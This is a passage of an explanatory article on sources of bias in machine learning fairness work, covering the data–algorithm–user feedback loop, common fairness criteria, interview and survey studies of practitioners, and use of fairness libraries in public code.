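# Data bias, algorithmic bias and user-side bias in machine learning fairness work

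## The three kinds of bias and the loop between them

Bias in machine learning is systematic distortion in what a system learns from data or in what it then produces. Fairness research focuses on distortions that disadvantage some groups of people. A machine learning system fits a model to past examples, called training data, and applies it to new cases to help decide, for example, which applicant to interview, which defendant to release or which web page to show first. Distortion can enter through the training data, the choices of the people who build and test the model, and the people who use the system, whose behaviour becomes new training data.

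*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the connection with a web search engine. Users click mostly on the results at the top of the list. The engine records those clicks and uses them as evidence of popularity and interest when it next ranks results. The top results therefore stay there and gain more clicks because of their position, not their quality, while a better page further down doesn't get the clicks it needs to move up.

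Mehrabi and colleagues draw this as a loop with three points (data, algorithm and user) and sort the biases they found in the literature onto the arrows between them. Data-to-algorithm bias is distortion in the training data that a model learns and reproduces. In this case, the model learns from a click record that overstates the merit of whatever came first. Algorithm-to-user bias is distortion that comes from the model, its evaluation or its interface and affects what users see and do. User-to-data bias arises because people produce the data, and it includes both social inequality recorded in the data and behaviour shaped by earlier models. Together the arrows form a feedback loop, in which outputs change behaviour, the behaviour becomes data and the data train the next model. The survey, as published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021, lists seven types of bias on the first arrow, five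 on the second and seven on the third.

### Data to algorithm

Measurement bias comes from how developers choose and measure the variables in a dataset. They can seldom record the quantity they care about, so they use a proxy, a variable that stands in for it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, draws on the defendant's earlier arrests and on arrests among friends and family. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there.

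*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), from which the survey takes this heading, explains that a poor proxy does lasting damage when its error differs between groups. With enough data, a model can overcome random error and converge on the parameters it would have reached with correct measurements, but more data of the same kind do not correct error that differs between groups. For conditions diagnosed from self-reported pain, doctors misdiagnose or fail to diagnose women more often than men, so diagnosis records understate illness among women. Such systematic error in one group's recorded outcomes is called label bias. It can also reinforce itself. A factory that monitors one group of workers more strictly will find more mistakes in that group, which can then justify more monitoring. Researchers have also modelled this pattern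 mathematically for predictive policing.

Representation bias comes from how developers sample a population. ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, drew about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests by Shankar and colleagues in which an ImageNet classifier did worse in categories such as "bridegroom" on pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India than on pictures from North America and Western Europe. A group is under-represented if it has too few examples relative either to its share of the population or to the number needed to train a reliable model, so even a sample that matches the population can under-represent it. For example, a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of an accurate sample, and the model may still be unreliable for that group.

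Aggregation bias arises when a single model or conclusion covers groups in which the variables relate to each other differently. Doctors use a blood measure called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes, but its levels vary in complex ways with ethnicity and sex. A single model of diabetic complications therefore probably won't be the best model for any group, even if the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Mehrabi and colleagues treat Simpson's paradox as a subtype of aggregation bias. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller fraction of women than of men to graduate study, but within individual departments women did as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

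Four headings remain on this arrow:

- Sampling bias is non-random sampling of subgroups, so that a trend in one dataset may vanish in the next.
- Omitted variable bias is the absence of something important from the model, such as the arrival of a cheaper competitor in a model of subscription cancellations.
- The longitudinal data fallacy is the reading of a snapshot as a history. Comments on the forum Reddit seemed to get shorter over the years, although each cohort of users wrote longer ones as time went on.
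- Linking bias is a mismatch between the connections in a social network and how its users really behave.

Suresh and Guttag use two imagined engineers to show why it helps to distinguish such faults. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and its performance on them improves. Her colleague's model, trained on human ratings, predicts the suitability of job candidates and finds women suitable much less often than men. He also collects more records of women, but the results don't change. More data helped the first model because it had lacked examples of women, but the second had learned from ratings that were a biased proxy for actual qualification, and the new records had the same kind of rating. Both engineers could call their problem "biased data", a phrase that Suresh and Guttag consider too broad to help anyone choose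 a remedy.

### Algorithm to user

In the narrow sense that the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues takes from the web researcher Baeza-Yates, algorithmic bias is bias that modelling choices add to the results and that is absent from the input data. Those choices include what training optimises, which penalties it applies, and whether developers fit one model to everybody or consider subgroups. A result from Samadi and colleagues, which the survey recounts, fits this definition well. They applied principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, to face photographs, and it reconstructed men's faces more accurately than women's even when the two sexes had equal weight in the sample.

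Amplification is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on imSitu, a dataset of images labeled with who is doing what. Men were the cooks in 33% of the dataset's cooking scenes, but the model labeled the cook as a man in only 16%. The skew came from the data, but the model roughly halved an already small share, so neither "data bias" nor the narrow sense of "algorithmic bias" describes the whole effect.

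User interaction bias comes partly from the interface and partly from users' own habits. Its two subtypes are presentation bias, which arises because people can click only on what they see, and ranking bias, which arises because they assume the top result is the most relevant and click on it more. Ranking bias is the middle step of the search-engine example. Popularity bias, which is classified separately, concerns the extra exposure that popular items receive, although fake reviews and automated accounts can create that popularity artificially.

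Emergent bias appears after a system's design is complete, when the user population, its values or the state of knowledge changes. For example, a telephone service designed for callers with one accent would develop emergent bias if it expanded into a region where people have a different accent.

Evaluation bias arises when developers test a model on an unsuitable benchmark (a standard dataset for comparing models) or with an unsuitable measure of success. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of the subjects in Adience and 79.6% in IJB-A, two benchmarks for face analysis. A product could fail often on darker-skinned women and still get a good average score, as later audits of commercial systems showed.

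### User to data

Historical bias remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the inequality exists in the world. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned women 5% of the time would match that fact, but people could still object that it reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Whether a search engine should match the real figure is a question of values that the data can't settle.

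Self-selection bias arises when people decide for themselves whether to be in the data. For instance, a political candidate's strongest supporters are the most likely to complete a poll about enthusiasm for that candidate.

Behavioural bias is a systematic difference in how people act across platforms, contexts or datasets. An emoji that looks different on two platforms can provoke different reactions and even misunderstandings. *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019), a review of the digital traces that people leave online, describes German Twitter users as more inclined to use hashtags and Korean users as more inclined to reply. It also cites a finding that about 75% of check-ins on Foursquare, an app on which people announce where they are, did not match users' real movements, and that the app's competitive, game-like features influenced what people reported. The app's design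 would therefore affect a model of city traffic trained on these check-ins.

This arrow also covers four other types of bias. Population bias occurs when a platform's users differ from the population of interest, for example because women favour Pinterest and men favour Reddit. Social bias occurs when other people influence someone's judgement, as when a reviewer raises a low score after seeing everyone else's high ones. Temporal bias comes from changes in behaviour over time; for example, people may drop a hashtag but go on discussing the topic. Content production bias occurs because people of different ages, sexes and countries write differently.

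### How much of the list concerns data

In ordinary speech, "data bias" means any distortion or inherited inequality already in a dataset when training starts, so it covers two of the three arrows. Someone working on a machine learning product who opens a dataset finds both faults of sampling and measurement and the inequalities and habits that users have left there, with nothing in the file to separate them. This wide sense covers 14 of the 19 headings, leaving five for the model, its tests and its interface. Anyone who used the list as a checklist would spend most of their time on data before looking at a single system. But the number of headings doesn't measure harm, and one badly chosen training objective could do more damage than several of the rarer data faults together.

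In the survey's first version, a 2019 preprint, Mehrabi and colleagues went further in the same direction by listing every type of bias in a section titled "Bias in Data". They included algorithmic bias, which they already defined as bias that is not present in the input data.

Other researchers classify bias differently, and the share they assign to data varies. Suresh and Guttag (2019) list six sources of harm, three of which arise when data are generated. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems*, Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues (2021) sort problems by the system component in which they appear. Training data are one of six components; the others are the input for a particular case, the output, the algorithm, third-party constraints and the user. A single problem can also fall into several categories. Orphanou and colleagues attribute the low ranking of women and people of colour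 on freelance marketplaces to users, data and third parties, because other customers had rated these workers lower and the training data were also biased.

Some individual biases could also be placed elsewhere in the loop. The survey puts evaluation bias on the algorithm-to-user arrow, although its examples are unrepresentative datasets. That placement can be defended because a benchmark helps decide which model reaches users and does not train the model, but fixing the bias would still largely mean collecting better data. Aggregation bias, in contrast, may belong with the algorithm instead of the data. Mehrabi and colleagues put it on the data side, while Suresh and Guttag assign it to the construction of the model. The survey's own definition of algorithmic bias also includes the choice between treating the data as a whole and considering subgroups, and this choice produces aggregation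 bias. Omitted variable bias raises the same doubt, since it concerns what developers leave out of a model. The survey also describes self-selection bias as a subtype of sampling bias but puts the two on different arrows.

Counting evaluation bias as a data bias would raise the data total to 15 of 19, and counting aggregation and omitted variable bias as model biases would lower it to 12. Data biases would be the majority either way. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions are intertwined and say they put each bias on the arrow where they thought it was most effective.

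The meaning of "data bias" varies. Olteanu and colleagues define it as a systematic distortion in sampled data "that compromises its representativeness". This definition excludes historical bias, which is present even in a perfectly representative sample of an unequal society. The wide sense of the term includes it, and much of the argument about whether data are the main cause of unfairness depends on which sense people are using.

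### Predecessors and extensions

Olteanu and colleagues credit Friedman and Nissenbaum with the first attempt at a comprehensive account of bias. Their paper, *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), sorted biases by whether they came from society, technology or use. The later survey took emergent bias from that paper and five more types from Suresh and Guttag (historical, representation, measurement, aggregation and evaluation bias). It took another five from an earlier version of the review by Olteanu and colleagues (population, behavioural, content production, linking and temporal bias), and three from Baeza-Yates (algorithmic, user interaction and social bias). The remaining five came from other sources.

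This ancestry partly explains the lopsided count, because Olteanu and colleagues set out to review social data and all five of their headings concern data. The survey also drew on Suresh and Guttag's 2019 scheme but has no heading for its sixth source, deployment bias. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for a task its builders did not intend, as when a court uses a score that predicts reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. The survey has no term for this use of a risk score, although it does name the effects an interface has on users' clicks. Deployment bias is a form of user-side bias, which arises from how people read and act on a system's output and from the data their behaviour then leaves.

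Suresh and Guttag's 2021 revision of their scheme, retitled *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, has seven sources. According to *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), the new source is learning bias, which covers modelling choices that widen differences in performance, and four of the seven sources now lie in building and using the model.

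Baeza-Yates had also arranged biases in a cycle before the survey did, with six of them in a ring, each passing biased data to the next. In *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias*, Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer (2018) noted that it is hard to tell where to intervene in a cycle. Writing largely from the music-streaming company Spotify, they turned the existing taxonomies into a checklist for product teams with three entry points: input data, algorithm and team decisions, and outcomes for particular groups of users. They warned that teams searching this way find more candidate biases than they can tackle, so they must also rank them by how harmful and widespread they are and by business priorities.

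The survey's preprint listed 23 biases without grouping them and showed the loop only in a figure. For the published version, Mehrabi and colleagues dropped three biases that concern the people who do the research: cause-effect bias (taking a correlation for a cause), observer bias (researchers projecting their expectations onto their material) and funding bias (reporting results that please a sponsor). They also made Simpson's paradox a subtype, which left 19 biases, and grouped these under the loop's arrows.

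*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) includes such people again. It describes more than forty sources of bias across six stages of a research project, from the literature review to publication, and adds two arrows to the original three. Data-to-user bias occurs when data mislead the analyst, and the survey's example is the same confusion of correlation with cause. User-to-user bias occurs when one person's bias passes to another through a one-sided reading of earlier work or a slanted report of results.

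They also define bias strictly as systematic error, so a real and well-measured difference between populations is not bias, however unfair it may be. This definition fits poorly with historical bias. Under it, an accurate count of female chief executives contains no bias, while Suresh and Guttag treat the same figure as the characteristic example of historical bias.

### Three fairness criteria and three places to intervene

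Researchers test for unfairness by comparing a model's outputs across a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. Mehrabi and colleagues collect ten definitions of fairness. Three of these recur in most experiments on reducing bias. Let A be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups. Let Y be the recorded outcome and Ŷ the model's prediction, where 1 is the favourable value for both.

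Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity requires the same rate among those whose recorded outcome is favourable, which means equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds requires this for both values of the outcome, so that false positive rates are equal as well:

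P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves those 90 people. The true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so equal opportunity and equalized odds hold, but the approval rates of 60% and 30% violate demographic parity. If the lender instead approves the 45 applicants most likely to repay in each group, demographic parity holds but the other two criteria fail. Only 75% of the people who would repay in the first group get a loan, compared with 100% in the second, and 15 people in the second group get loans they will not repay.

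Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat the recorded outcome as correct, so they are vulnerable to label bias. The hiring model in the engineers' story could satisfy either one when checked against the human ratings and still reject qualified women whom the raters had marked down. Demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome, so label bias does not affect it in this way, but it also ignores differences between groups that may be legitimate. Suresh and Guttag consider it sensible in hiring, where the law may forbid any use of sex or ethnicity, and inappropriate in medicine, where both can matter when interpreting a patient's symptoms.

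Methods for reducing bias fall into three families according to what they change. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training procedure by adding a fairness term to the objective or imposing a fairness constraint. Post-processing changes the outputs of the finished model, for example by setting a different decision threshold for each group.

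The choice among the three families often depends on access, since a team that buys a finished model can only post-process it. Developers don't have to fix a bias at the stage where it arose. They can use a threshold to offset a skew that came from the sample, or reweight the data to restrain a model that amplifies small differences. All three families act between the dataset and the model's output, so none of them stops a judge from reading a risk score as a recommended sentence.

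## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed machine learning practitioners, meaning people in any role on a team that builds or runs a product using machine learning, to learn where they look for bias. Most respondents named data as the main source of unfairness and the main place to fix it. They also described many faults that more data would not fix. In one recent set of interviews, practitioners who were asked about fairness techniques most often answered that their team used none.

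### Training data first

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of fairness work in commercial product teams. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 large companies, then analysed 267 responses to an anonymous survey. The interviewees worked on products that included image captioning, web search, chatbots, speech recognition and tutoring software. In the 29 longer interviews, the researchers asked about particular episodes at each stage of development, from collecting data to repairing a finished product. They also asked what each person would have wanted to ask an all-knowing oracle at the time, so that people wouldn't limit their answers to existing tools.

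Many interviewees said their teams usually see the training data, rather than the model, as the most important place to intervene. Academic researchers at the time mostly took the dataset as given and changed the algorithm instead. In the survey, 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over collecting and selecting data, and 58% of that group said they already considered fairness at those stages.

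In the survey, 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem reported collecting more training data, which made it the most common remedy. But only 21% of the 267 respondents, or about 56 people, belonged to such teams. Respondents saw the questions about remedies only if their team had already detected a problem. About 41 people therefore reported collecting more data, or 15% of the whole sample. A team could have tried several remedies, so the 73% figure doesn't establish that teams collected data first or that the new data helped.

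How the researchers recruited people also limits what the percentages mean. They used snowball sampling, in which early contacts invite colleagues, and for the interviews they also approached teams whose products had been in the news for unfair behaviour. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured people unusually committed to fairness. Many contacts declined because they feared bad publicity, so some teams with serious problems may be missing. Such a sample can't show what share of the industry starts with data. It is more useful for finding obstacles, because those that stop committed people will probably stop others too.

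Even if they looked to data first, most interviewees' teams had no process for collecting balanced or representative data. One data scientist said the team took whatever was available. A product manager on one image-captioning team called data collection the default starting point, while a developer on another called it a last resort because of its cost. But a developer on the first team said that estimates of how much data a fix would need were often wrong, and that finding out could take two weeks.

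That first team also addressed a data bias by changing its system's output. Its captioning system often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses, and the team traced the error to imbalances in the training data. The team solved the problem by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional".

One team was working on automated essay scoring. To score African American students fairly, its model needed examples of high-scoring essays by these students, which were rare in the data. An engineer wanted to know which schools to collect essays from, because otherwise the team would have to pay to have every essay scored to find the few it needed. The team also suspected that irrelevant features of an essay influenced the human scorers, which would mean the scores contained label bias. To test this, the engineer proposed mixing in artificial essays that had the same content as real ones but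 were rewritten in another group's style, and seeing whether the scores changed.

Holstein and colleagues heard much about problems found after release. In their survey, 51% of respondents rated it "very" or "extremely" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only once a system was in use, despite earlier user studies. One software engineer expected to learn of unfairness when "someone raises hell online". Of the respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some existed.

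One reason teams struggled to correct the under-representation of a group was that they couldn't tell who belonged in it. Customers complained that one captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified those from others. Nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like, which made it hard to add pictures of them.

Practitioners also recognised problems of user-side bias and feedback loops, although they had few tools for either. A web-search team experimented with more varied pictures for the query "CEO", but found in user studies that many people regarded this as unethical manipulation of the results. A manager in speech recognition pointed out that when users supply a product's training data, groups that use the product less also contribute less data, and wanted ways to encourage them to use it. A data scientist working on mentoring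 software wanted to try the system on simulated students first, because its personalised advice would feed back into later data over a long period.

### The picture in 2025 and 2026

The later studies differ in how they prompted people, which affects how much can be inferred from the word "data" in the answers. In *Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025) gave respondents a list of practices and asked them to rate each one's effect on fairness, how often it is applied and how much effort it takes. The 28 practices came from the research literature. They recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey participants, and kept 155 of 246 responses after removing incomplete or careless ones and those from people without machine learning experience. Because the full list was too long, they split it into three questionnaires,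 so each practice had only 47 to 56 raters.

The researchers then used cluster analysis to group practices with similar patterns of answers. The group with the highest frequency contained four practices, all from the data preparation category: balancing a dataset, searching it for discrimination, transforming data or features to meet fairness constraints, and using multitask learning to improve the representation of disadvantaged groups. The catalogue had seven data preparation practices and 21 others. Multitask learning is ordinarily a way of training a model, though, so it counts as data preparation mainly because the catalogue lists it there.

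How often respondents used a practice did not match how beneficial they thought it was. They placed balancing and feature transformation in the lowest of three impact groups, although ratings in that group still ranged from average to high. They gave strong ratings to several testing and validation practices that they reported using less often. Voria and colleagues suggest lack of resources, awareness or organisational support as possible barriers.

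The frequency ratings may also be too high, because some respondents may have counted practices they use for reasons other than fairness. For example, an engineer who balances a dataset to improve accuracy could easily report it as a fairness practice. Fewer than about 5% of answers on any of the three scales were "I have no idea", which Voria and colleagues take as a sign that respondents knew the practices. But the researchers had screened for experience of machine learning, not fairness work, and 59% of respondents had spent only one to three years in their current role.

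Open-ended questions produced a similar order of concerns. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. They recruited most of them through an open call on LinkedIn that did not mention fairness, so their sample should include a smaller share of people already keen on fairness than the one from 2018. Twelve of the 26 defined fairness in terms of data, ten in terms of the model's behaviour and four as an ethical or operational duty, though one person could count in several groups. Asked for examples from their own work, 13 described problems of data quality, balance or representation. An AI engineer in Ecuador described a recognition model that kept making mistakes on Black people there because the dataset came from the United States.

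The answers about what teams do are less encouraging. Seven participants used data-based techniques to promote fairness, two used model-based ones such as tools that explain a model's decisions, and 11 reported no technique at all. Only three applied explicit fairness metrics, while 11 relied on general performance measures such as accuracy. Sixteen left fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines, and one researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake" compared with product features.

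Some of the emphasis on data in these interviews comes from the questions and from participants' unfamiliarity with the topic. Boufaied and colleagues asked how fairness concerns arise early in a project. All 13 coded answers concerned data, but data preparation happens early in a project, so the question made such answers more likely. Several participants also began by confusing fairness with accuracy. One said that a model with more than 80% accuracy was fair, and the interviewers then gave a definition and an example of favouritism. Routine data cleaning could also count as fairness work. One data scientist listed deleting outliers as a way to handle fairness requirements, and also described treating customers with incomes above 10 million dollars as outliers because there were too few of them to model, which excluded a small group.

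Practitioners also meant different things by "data". For most of the engineers whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, it meant balance and coverage, which are matters of sampling. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on professionals' experiences of AI bias, it mostly meant history. One project manager said, "When you feed a system human history, you're also feeding it human prejudice." Other participants blamed employers who reward speed and accuracy over reflection, and one developer said that fairness depended on what a company valued. Malone-Gawu interviewed data scientists, founders, consultants and others in North America for 45 to 75 minutes each and compared their accounts with public documents and four case studies. The dissertation reports nine interviews, although its table of participants has ten entries and one passage mentions eleven.

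These participants were describing historical bias. Before analysing the interviews, Malone-Gawu chose a theoretical framework centred on social power and habits of thought. That choice probably made themes of inherited inequality more prominent than they would be in a study by software engineers.

In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026) looked for warning signs that practitioners notice before any harm occurs. They borrowed the idea from "code smells", patterns in a program that suggest deeper faults. They studied 25 professionals on four projects at one Brazilian software company. Most gave interviews lasting 17 to 35 minutes, and three answered in writing. The projects included a sign-language translator and a system that recognises a user's face so that a robotic arm can apply lipstick. The interviews took place in June and July 2024,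 though the paper dates from August 2026.

De Souza Santos and colleagues identified six "bias smells", two of which directly concern data. Context oversimplification means training under simpler conditions than real ones, such as filming people against a plain background that contrasts with their clothes and skin. Dataset imbalance means unequal representation of groups or classes. Two more, inadequate metrics and ad hoc testing, let such faults go unnoticed. One participant described a model with 90% accuracy that had misclassified an entire class. The last two smells concern people: developers who don't consider how users differ, and teams whose members have similar backgrounds. The study reports no counts for the six, so the list doesn't show which worried practitioners most.

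The table groups the main themes of all five studies by the arrows of the loop between data, algorithm and user. It includes problems that participants raised and, for the study by Voria and colleagues, practices that participants rated.

| Study | Data to algorithm | Algorithm to user | User to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Unbalanced collection; too few examples of some groups | Faults found after release; lack of fairness metrics | Biased human scorers; uneven use of products that collect data |
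| Voria and colleagues | Balancing and transforming data | Fairness testing; adjustment and analysis of outputs | Search for discrimination recorded in data |
| Boufaied and colleagues | Imbalance, poor labels and missing regions | Influence of protected attributes; weak testing; behaviour of language models | AI-generated material in datasets |
| Malone-Gawu | Datasets that omit or stereotype groups | Excessive trust in outputs | Historical inequality; feedback loops |
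| De Souza Santos and colleagues | Simplified contexts; imbalance | Inadequate metrics; ad hoc testing | Annotators' assumptions |

Some entries could be classified differently. Scorers' and annotators' judgements enter the data because people produce it, but they also create label bias, which belongs to the first arrow. Deadlines, employers' priorities and team make-up do not fit any of the arrows because they influence choices at every stage.

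In studies that kept counts, practitioners name data most often, but they also say a lot about metrics and testing. They say much less about how people read and act on a system's output. Rare exceptions are the search users who objected to altered results and Malone-Gawu's participants, who raised overreliance on automated systems. None of the six bias smells or the 28 practices on Voria and colleagues' list concerns what users do with a result.

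### Why they start with data

Few of the practitioners quoted in these studies explain outright why they begin with data, and those who come closest point to its effect. One respondent to Voria and colleagues believed pre-processing was generally "far more effective" than dealing with bias during or after the analysis. A project manager told Boufaied and colleagues that data was the backbone of the project, and a data scientist said that the balance of the data directly affects a model's fairness. Experience also plays a part. The product manager whose captioning team started with data said its developers had experimented with their models enough to guess how much more would make a difference.

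Practitioners also give reasons for not starting with the data. The captioning team treated data collection as a last resort because of its cost. Another of Voria and colleagues' respondents thought fair data could bring the biggest improvement but was the hardest route, because it meant discarding data from earlier experiments and losing the comparison with their results.

The remaining explanations are inferences, some made by the researchers and some only suggested by practitioners' accounts. Voria and colleagues propose that data preparation is common because it fits with what engineers already do. This is plausible for balancing and transforming data, which are part of most machine learning courses and projects. They also suggest that practitioners favour practices that take little effort, even when these are less effective. Their results support this explanation less well, because respondents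 put at least three of the four most frequent practices in the two groups with the higher effort ratings.

A team can commission new recordings or photographs only if it has some control over data collection, which users of a fixed public dataset lack. Holstein and colleagues found that about two-thirds of respondents' teams had some control, and they criticise researchers for designing methods as if none did. But control alone doesn't explain why some teams prefer to collect new data, since the team that called collection a last resort evidently had the option too.

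More examples may also raise a model's overall accuracy, which matters where fairness work is rarely rewarded. In the 2018 survey, 21% of respondents said that their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". Most interviewees said that their organisations generally did not reward fairness work, and they often did it on their own time and initiative. An engineer in this position can present new data as an ordinary product improvement, which is harder to do with a fairness constraint on training, especially if it lowers accuracy. Boufaied and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this explanation, since most participants left fairness out of trade-offs and many worked to client deadlines. None of these researchers tested the explanation, for instance by comparing teams that reward fairness work with teams that don't.

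Missing demographic records could push teams in the same direction. Most methods for measuring unfairness require each person's protected attributes, but many teams have only coarser information or none. American school districts, for example, often forbid companies to collect this information from pupils. Of the survey respondents whom Holstein and colleagues asked about tools for auditing without individual records, 70% said such tools would be very or extremely useful. One team working on automated hiring built a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it. A team without such records can't calculate equal opportunity or equalized odds, but it can still gather data from a new region or a different kind of school.

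That explanation applies only to broad data collection. Balancing a dataset by ethnicity requires the same records as measuring a model's errors by ethnicity, so the explanation can't account for why balancing was so common in Voria and colleagues' survey, unless many respondents were balancing something else, such as the number of examples with each outcome.

The way people talk about bias may direct attention to data. Holstein and colleagues observe that press coverage often uses the phrase "bias in, bias out", though they don't show that it influences engineers. Practitioners do reason in similar terms. One of Malone-Gawu's participants, a strategist for inclusive AI, said that the machine "just learns from what we give it". Someone who takes this literally attributes bias to the data alone, which leaves out algorithmic bias and the effects of the interface.

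The most directly supported of these explanations is that practitioners believe data work is effective, although the support comes from remarks by a handful of people. Control, weak rewards and missing records are well-documented conditions of the work, but their influence on where teams start is still conjecture.

### Teams that build on another company's model

Many products are now built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one company trains and others adapt or use as a service. A team that builds on one usually can't inspect or change the original training data. The team can rewrite its instructions to the model, train the model further on its own examples (fine-tuning), choose which documents the model uses, or filter the model's answers. If control over data is a strong reason to start fairness work with the data, these teams should start elsewhere.

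The interviews offer only scattered remarks on these types of bias. A research and development specialist who worked on a chatbot told Boufaied and colleagues that the team gave it the same query with Christian and Muslim test cases and compared the results. The team also rephrased queries many times, kept the meaning the same, and chose the wordings that made the chatbot's responses less sensitive to protected attributes. Both methods involve testing and adjustment at the output end. However, a wording that works in a test may protect few members of the public, because they will phrase questions in their own way.

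The same specialist still thought about data. When a new dataset arrived, the team discussed sensitive attributes with its stakeholders and wrote fairness requirements to check the chatbot against. An AI consultant also worried that a language model's invented answers might affect fairness, and complained of restricted access to data. The consultant still said that fairness "from data perspective" always came first. Both now seem to use "data" to mean the material their own team holds.

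Other participants attributed the difficulty to the model. An engineer in banking and telecommunications said that large language models "always show unfairness" and that their behaviour was the main challenge in checking for it. Another specialist was concerned about fine-tuning and about AI-generated images that had entered a project's data without the team noticing at first. Such images can create a feedback loop between companies, in which one company's model generates images and another company trains a model on them.

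Some practitioners blame training data they can't access. One of Malone-Gawu's participants, a consultant who worked with image generators, said, "You can tell what datasets they used." The consultant was judging from the pictures, which kept defaulting to the same look even when variety was requested. An unrepresentative dataset may well be the cause, but the training procedure or later tuning could also narrow a model's output, and someone outside the company can't easily tell these causes apart.

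These remarks come from about half a dozen people, and the interviewers did not set out to compare teams that own their training data with teams that don't. The remarks are consistent with the idea that control over the data affects what teams do more than what they believe. A team without access to the data tests outputs and changes prompts, but its members may still describe the problem as one of data.

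### What self-report cannot show

Interviews and surveys record what practitioners believe about the causes of bias. In 2018, interviewees said that their teams often struggled to find the cause of an unexpected fairness problem, especially with models they regarded as black boxes, and some had wasted much time on dead ends. Of the survey respondents, 63% said that tools to help them decide whether to work on the data or the model would be very or extremely useful. The beliefs of people who need help with that decision are weak evidence about whether data are the main source of bias.

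Reported practice may also differ from actual practice. Voria and colleagues told respondents at the start that the survey was about fairness, which gave them some reason to present their habits favourably, and the survey's measure of frequency included practices that respondents were merely willing to adopt. In public code, in-processing is the more common approach. Commercial teams that keep their code private may work differently from people who publish it, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other.

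De Souza Santos and colleagues did the most to check practitioners' accounts against their behaviour. They followed two of the company's internal discussion groups during three periods up to February 2026 and read testing documents from one project. However, the only field note they quote is about whether efficiency matters as much as accuracy and how AI might reduce carbon emissions, so it provides little support for a claim about bias. Contracts also prevented them from releasing full transcripts, which makes independent checking difficult.

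Data come up prominently in both studies, but comparing them can't show whether the emphasis on data has risen or fallen since 2018, because the studies had different kinds of participants and asked different questions. Holstein and colleagues interviewed people from large technology companies, some of which had already faced public criticism, whereas most of Boufaied and colleagues' participants worked in teams of four to twelve people in many countries.

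The choice of participants matters most for user-side bias. These researchers all questioned people who design, build, manage or advise on systems. They work with datasets and test scores every day but often learn about users through complaints. A judge who misreads a risk score, or an applicant who never learns why a company rejected her, may not complain to the developer. Developers seldom mention such cases in interviews, but this is poor evidence that the cases are rare.

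## What code, research papers and official rules concentrate on

Outsiders can read or count what is in public code, research papers and regulations, which they cannot do with interviews. Interviewees talked mostly about data, but public code and software engineering papers focus more on the model. European law is most detailed about data, while New York City's law on hiring software covers only the results that software produces.

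### Fairness libraries in public code

A fairness library is a package of ready-made functions that programmers import to measure or reduce unfairness. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, where developers share code, for projects that used any of 13 such libraries. The two most popular were AI Fairness 360, which IBM developed, and Fairlearn, a community project. The search found 1,885 candidates. The researchers kept 204 after removing those that mentioned a library without using it and some that were unsuitable for other reasons.

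About 71% of these projects were for teaching or exploring the libraries. The other 60 applied them to a practical problem, and the figures for reducing bias cover only this group. One project looked for ethnic bias in data on the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police. Its developer measured the unfairness of a model's predictions, reweighted the training data and measured the data again. Another project, on credit scoring, tested eight strengths of a fairness penalty during training and applied two post-processing methods to five types of model.

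Das and colleagues report how often developers used each family of methods in two ways:

| Family | Share of uses | Count by type of method |
|---|---|---|
| In-processing (changes the training procedure) | 44.8% | 25 |
| Pre-processing (changes the training data) | 37.9% | 16 |
| Post-processing (changes the outputs) | 17.2% | 8 |

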